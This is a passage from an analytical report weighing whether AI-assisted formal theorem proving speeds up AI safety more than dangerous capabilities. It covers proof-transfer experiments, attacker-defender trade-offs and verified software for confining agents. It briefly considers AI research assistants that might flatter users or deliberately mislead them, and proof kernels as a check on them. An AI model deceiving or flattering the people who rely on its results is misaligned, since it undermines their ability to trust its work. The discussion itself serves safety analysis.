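With a 2% speed-up, research that would have taken 36 months takes about 35.3 (36 / 1.02), and the project reduces exposure by more than half. The break-even point is a speed-up of about 9%, at which the research finishes three months sooner (36 / 1.09 ≈ 33) and cancels the three months gained on the verified software. Above that, for example at 10%, the project increases exposure.

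Suppose there is a 50% chance that another company would have done the same work at the same time. This halves the project's expected effect but does not change whether it is good or bad. That can change only if others would have done one part of the work without the other. If others would have finished the verified software by month 37 anyway, then even in the 2% case the project only makes the danger arrive sooner, and exposure rises from 1.0 to 1.7 months. If other companies would have sped up AI research by 2% anyway, the project should be credited with the full three months.

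Exposure also leaves out the total time available. In the 2% case, the dangerous systems arrive three weeks earlier, which leaves less time for work that money and computing power cannot speed up much, such as negotiating a treaty.

### Using results from an author nobody trusts

AI systems may soon do much of the research on AI safety. People will then have to decide whether to rely on results from systems that might flatter them, make mistakes or deliberately mislead them. A formal proof removes part of this problem because the proof assistant's kernel checks it the same way no matter who wrote it. For this reason, Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models.

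This advantage is greater for safety than for AI research in general. A company can run a new training algorithm and measure whether it is faster, but watching an AI system for a month cannot establish that it will never leak a secret.

One objection is that most safety research does not consist of theorems. A proof kernel cannot check an AI system's advice about which risks to study first, or its explanation of why another model behaved badly. One reply is that formal proofs can help train models to judge ordinary arguments, and recent experiments provide some support for this. But those models would still be fallible, and people would have to trust their judgments, whereas they need not trust a prover because the kernel checks its proofs.

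### Attack and defence

A defender has to remove every usable flaw in a program, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and testing finds each one with an independent probability of 95%. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Raising the detection rate to 99% still leaves an 18% chance. A proof that rules out the whole class of flaws eliminates that chance for the code and properties it covers, so a defender can gain more from proof than from better testing.

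Kleppmann expects developers to verify far more software as the cost falls. He does not discuss attackers, but if he is right, they will have fewer programs to exploit. Some people in AI safety hope that wider verification could eventually make strong security and privacy normal for computers.

Finding flaws also helps attackers. When a property is false, a prover may produce a counterexample, and a counterexample to "this program never writes outside its own memory" is close to a working attack. Attackers don't need a full specification, because a few general properties, such as never crashing, apply to almost any program.

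Defenders can act first by running the same tools on their own code before releasing it, and they need to do so only once per version. This works well for new software from careful developers, but it does little for a router or hospital scanner that nobody updates. Publishing a fix can also show attackers what was wrong with the older version. Easier proving may therefore protect new software while helping attackers exploit old software. Whether it helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly people repair or replace what they already use.

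Even with better provers, defenders still have to decide what to prove, so the hope of secure computers everywhere depends at least as much on specifications as on provers.

An unbreakable operating system would protect a hospital, but it would also protect a developer hiding a dangerous training run. This resembles Nielsen's missile shield, which is defensive in itself but may enable something worse. Such security mainly hinders covert surveillance, however. Inspections agreed to by both sides do not rely on unknown flaws, and verified software could make the inspectors' own equipment more trustworthy.

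### Is mathematics running ahead of AI research?

In May 2026, an argument circulated among AI safety researchers that by early 2027 an AI system will prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than anyone except perhaps a single expert on the topic, and that AI is improving much faster at mathematics than at automating AI research. If so, people will for a time get better at verifying and understanding AI systems faster than those systems speed up their own development.

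On this argument, the period is most valuable if alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, turns out to be hard. Ordinary trial and error may suffice if alignment is easy, but guarantees are more valuable if it is hard, and they have just become easier to produce. The limits would then be tools for writing specifications, methods for getting useful proofs out of models, and organisations able to fund both. Almost nobody, on this account, was building a system that could turn more than $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety.

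The prediction about mathematics looks good so far. AI systems solved long-standing open problems in 2026, in some cases with machine-checked proofs, although mathematicians directed part of the work. The comparison with AI research is harder to assess because no common scale measures ability in both fields. The argument relied partly on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which gave median dates of June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If those dates are right, the period would last one to two years. It could be much shorter, since AI systems can speed up research long before they outperform every researcher.

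The weakest part of the argument is the inference from better proving to a better understanding of AI systems. It holds only if someone can turn the important questions into mathematics. Critics say there are hardly any well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. They compare this with physics and economics, where reducing a question to precise mathematics is usually most of the work. On this view, safety research needs new concepts more than guarantees. Some critics add that an AI system could be superhuman at proof but poor at inventing concepts. People might not notice this weakness for some time, because the system would still solve nearly every problem they gave it.

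One reply is that making proofs easier to produce also helps researchers develop concepts, because they can quickly find out what a definition implies. Suppose a researcher defines an AI system as "obedient" if it never acts against an instruction. A prover shows that a system that never acts satisfies this definition, so she can reject the definition within minutes and try a stronger one.

This reply is convincing for fields that already have a good deal of theory, such as the study of circuits (the parts of a neural network that carry out identifiable tasks). It is less convincing for questions that nobody has defined precisely enough to test, such as whether different AI systems would come to share moral views. The reply therefore supports using provers in particular branches of safety research, but it doesn't show that the whole field will soon move faster than AI capabilities.

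### Theory that speeds up capabilities

Better theory can also make AI systems more powerful. Singular learning theory, for example, uses geometry to study which solutions a network settles on in training. A full account might explain how models go wrong, but it might also lead to faster training methods. Theory has made training more efficient at least once before. A result known as muP lets developers carry training settings over from a small network to a large one, which saves them expensive trials.

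Those who favour theory answer that muP is an exception. Deep learning has advanced for about twenty years with little help from theory because researchers can try many designs and keep what works. Safety research cannot always proceed this way, because the first failure of a very capable system might leave no chance to try again. It therefore depends more on theory than capability research does.

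That difference is real, but the historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because theory was slow and laborious during those twenty years. If proofs took less work, theory would become easier for everyone, and a company with large computing resources could turn a new theorem about training into a product very quickly. It would be safer to use provers on questions whose answers mainly concern limits and failures, though researchers may not know in advance which questions those are.

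### Shared bottlenecks

AI systems are unreliable on questions that have no answer to check against, such as which of two research plans is more promising. This limits their usefulness for both safety and capabilities research. Improving their judgement could therefore speed up both, and capabilities researchers have far more computing power to make use of the improvement.

This objection is less serious for formal proof than for most skills. A kernel can reliably check a prover's work, but open-ended questions have no such check, so a better prover doesn't directly remove the shared weakness. The objection applies more strongly to models that write specifications. A model that could turn "keep patients' records private" into a precise and adequate statement would probably also be good at turning a vague research idea into an experiment.

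People sometimes say that improving a skill for safety is easy because companies have neglected it, and also that doing so cannot speed up AI development because companies have already tried everything easy. These claims conflict if the skill matters for both safety and AI development.

*Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* raises the broadest form of the worry that such progress adds risk. The discussion was prompted by the founding of the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics. The author of the opening post welcomes the possibility that automated proving could make AI systems' motives easier to understand, but sees no way to limit what superhuman mathematical reasoning could do and cannot rule out that it would extend to pursuing goals in the real world. The author reasons that formal mathematics records thoughts unusually precisely, so a model that learns to predict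 the next result might learn to think like a mathematician. One commenter calls this unlikely. Experiments on transfer, which test whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others, can help settle part of the disagreement.

### Does training on proofs improve other reasoning?

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge each step of an argument. They first had language models write formal solutions to logic problems and formal proofs about school-level word problems, then used the SMT solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to mark 40,000 steps as right or wrong. Suppose a problem gives three facts: A, A implies B, and B implies C. A step that derives B from A and "A implies B" is right, but one that derives C from B and "A implies B" is wrong because it should have used "B implies C".

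The team trained two small models on these labels and tested them on problems in ordinary language. For each problem, a model chose the best of seven proposed solutions. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct.

| Type of problem | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
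| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |
| Knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8% → 54.8% | 58.0% → 60.4% |
| Puzzles about times, objects and sorting words | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |

Llama improved clearly on two kinds of problem that look nothing like formal proof, while Qwen's gains there were small enough to be chance. Training Llama only on the Isabelle proofs raised its average over five tests from 75.3% to 80.4%, so the proofs helped even without the logic problems. The training also made one model too strict, and it marked a step as wrong for rounding 5.444… to 5.44.

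In a newer experiment, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026, *LeanPRM*) had Claude models write proofs that paired each sentence with a matching Lean step. The models got no feedback from Lean, so any mistakes were genuine. Lean then checked the steps in order. Every sentence before the first failure was labelled correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones were labelled incorrect. A second model removed cases where only the Lean code was wrong. This gave 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

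The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge the sentences without seeing any Lean. For comparison, they used the same method to train copies on human labels and on ordinary mathematics problems.

| Training | Held-out Lean-labelled proofs | Olympiad proofs graded by people | School to Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
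| Human labels | 60.3 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

The columns use different measures of accuracy, so scores can be compared only within a column. Training on Lean's labels helped far more with Olympiad proofs than training on human labels did, but human labels were better for the last benchmark, ProcessBench. Practice at solving problems did not help. The gain therefore came from learning to check steps, not from extra mathematical training.

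The same method labelled the held-out proofs and the training proofs, so the first column is less impressive than it looks. Some of those labels are also wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps marked as mathematical errors and judged 13 of 30 to be sound in each of the two most common categories. The Olympiad result is better evidence because it relies on other people's grades. However, four large commercial models scored between 80.7 and 85.4 on that test without this training, so the experiment does not show that Lean's labels would improve the strongest models.

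Both experiments trained judges, whereas Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, trained models to write the arguments themselves. For every step, the model names the facts it uses, the conclusion and the rule of logic. An SMT solver then looks for a situation in which those facts are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, later steps may build on the conclusion. For example, if engineers and managers both have access to a file, it is a common mistake to conclude that Alex has no access because Alex is not a manager. The solver catches this because Alex may be an engineer. The training also gives credit for a correct answer only to the steps that the answer depends on.

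Accuracy reportedly rose on three logic benchmarks with four base models. The benchmark problems include their premises in both formal logic and words, so the tests are close to the training tasks.

Earlier results vary with the training method. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, report substantial gains from training on artificial logic problems. Kamoi and colleagues, however, report limited transfer until they translated the symbolic solutions into ordinary language and used a training method designed to reduce forgetting. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that some models' gains from training on informal mathematics did not transfer to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained to imitate worked solutions. This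 matters because developers now train many provers by reinforcement learning.

The largest gain on general questions came from training on logic puzzles. *SynLogic* (2025) added 35 kinds of automatically checked puzzles to training on mathematics and programming, which raised scores by more than 10 points on a hard general reasoning benchmark and more than 2 points on graduate-level science questions.

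Transfer therefore exists, and it seems most reliable when a model learns to judge steps. But none of these experiments tested whether training on formal proofs makes a model better at programming or AI research, the transfer that would matter most for risk. *SynLogic* included a programming benchmark, but it trained models on puzzles rather than proofs. In the invented example, the verdict reversed when the speed-up of AI research reached 9%, and no measurement so far shows whether the true speed-up from any project is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

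The transfer that does exist affects both safety and risk. A model that can find mistakes in ordinary arguments could help people check an AI system's advice. It could also supply the reward for training more capable systems on questions with no final answer to compare against. The judge trained by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues already picks correct Olympiad proofs from a set of attempts more often than chance, which improves the output of the model that wrote them.

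### When general models write the proofs

An older argument for provers assumed they were narrow. A program that searched for proofs much as AlphaGo searched for moves seemed unlikely to speed up AI research in general. Proponents of this argument also said they would be less hopeful if provers became systems that read and understand mathematical papers. General language models produced most of the leading mathematical results of 2026, so the argument no longer applies to the strongest provers.

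Much of the influence seems to run from general ability to proving, so the link between them does not show that work on proving causes general progress. *Numina-Lean-Agent* uses a general coding agent as its prover, and its developers can improve it by replacing the underlying model, with no further training. Earlier, in *MA-LoT* (2025), training a Lean prover only on reasoning in ordinary language gave minimal improvement, and the prover needed Lean examples before it made much progress. General models have evidently learned enough Lean since then to work as provers.

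If provers mostly inherit their ability from general models, a small project to improve them adds little danger. It also adds little benefit, because the next general model may surpass the improved prover within months. But if companies use proof checkers as a large source of rewards when they train general models, success in Lean could also improve general ability, as the experiments on transfer suggest. How much the companies have gained this way is not publicly known.

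Provers would also improve without encouragement from people concerned with safety. Mistral AI presented its Lean agent, Leanstral, as a way around human review, which it described as the main obstacle to faster engineering. Customers will pay to avoid that obstacle. The $15 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on a single mathematical problem is a sizeable fraction of the £59 million that ARIA set aside for its entire safeguarded AI programme. Bostrom's assumption that nobody can stop a commercially valuable technology seems to fit machine proving well.

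### Four kinds of work

The results of the three tests differ across parts of the field. The ratings below are this report's own assessment, based on the evidence above, and no published study has measured them.

| Work | Brings safety uses forward | Brings dangerous capabilities forward | Would happen anyway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger provers | Somewhat | Unknown, possibly a lot | Very likely | About neutral, could be harmful |
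| Verification tools | Considerably | A little | Partly | Probably favourable |
| Specifications | Considerably | Very little, except for general methods of writing them | Least likely | Favourable |
| Verified infrastructure | Directly, once people use it | Very little | Depends on who pays | Favourable |

Proof is becoming less of an obstacle for ordinary software. In its work on Signal, DeepMind's team spent most of its effort deciding what to prove. Stronger provers would still help with large systems and difficult invariants, but companies already have strong reasons to build them. The main uncertainty is whether training on formal proofs also makes a model better at AI research. If an experiment showed a substantial improvement, the verdict on stronger provers would become negative, especially for projects that publish their training methods, but it would become mildly positive if careful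 experiments found no such effect.

**Verification tools** include translators from Rust to Lean, independent proof checkers and formal models of processors. They make existing provers useful for real code and help anyone who needs to check work from an untrusted source. Some will appear anyway because companies need them, but others, such as a second kernel that nobody can sell, are easier to neglect. Their main risk is that any automatic checker can also be used to train coding models, as Tan did with Dafny. The added risk is probably small, since ordinary tests already give companies plenty of programming exercises, but it would be larger for tools designed to produce millions of new tasks.

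A precise specification of how a medical device or an encryption standard should behave doesn't make AI systems more capable. It may help an attacker look for programs that violate it, but it helps the defender at least as much. Other people can reuse a specification, so whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit, and companies are likely to write too few. General methods for producing specifications automatically deserve more caution because they depend on the kind of judgement that AI research also needs.

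Specifications of how AI systems themselves should behave would be far more valuable than any of these, but nobody can yet write them for most of the behaviour that matters. Funding this work will help only if researchers can find the concepts they are missing.

**Verified infrastructure** means finished components such as operating systems, encryption libraries and the software that isolates AI agents. These protect people only after someone installs them, and Kleppmann suspects that engineering culture will soon replace technology as the limiting factor. Large companies will verify some of their own products anyway, so outside help should make more difference for a water company or a volunteer-run software library, where the people harmed by a bug are not the ones who would pay for the proof.

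Even a verified system for confining agents can add risk, because a company that has one may feel able to run more capable agents or give them more freedom. That is reasonable if the proof covers the ways those agents could cause harm, but if it covers only memory isolation, the company may take a larger risk than it would have without the proof.
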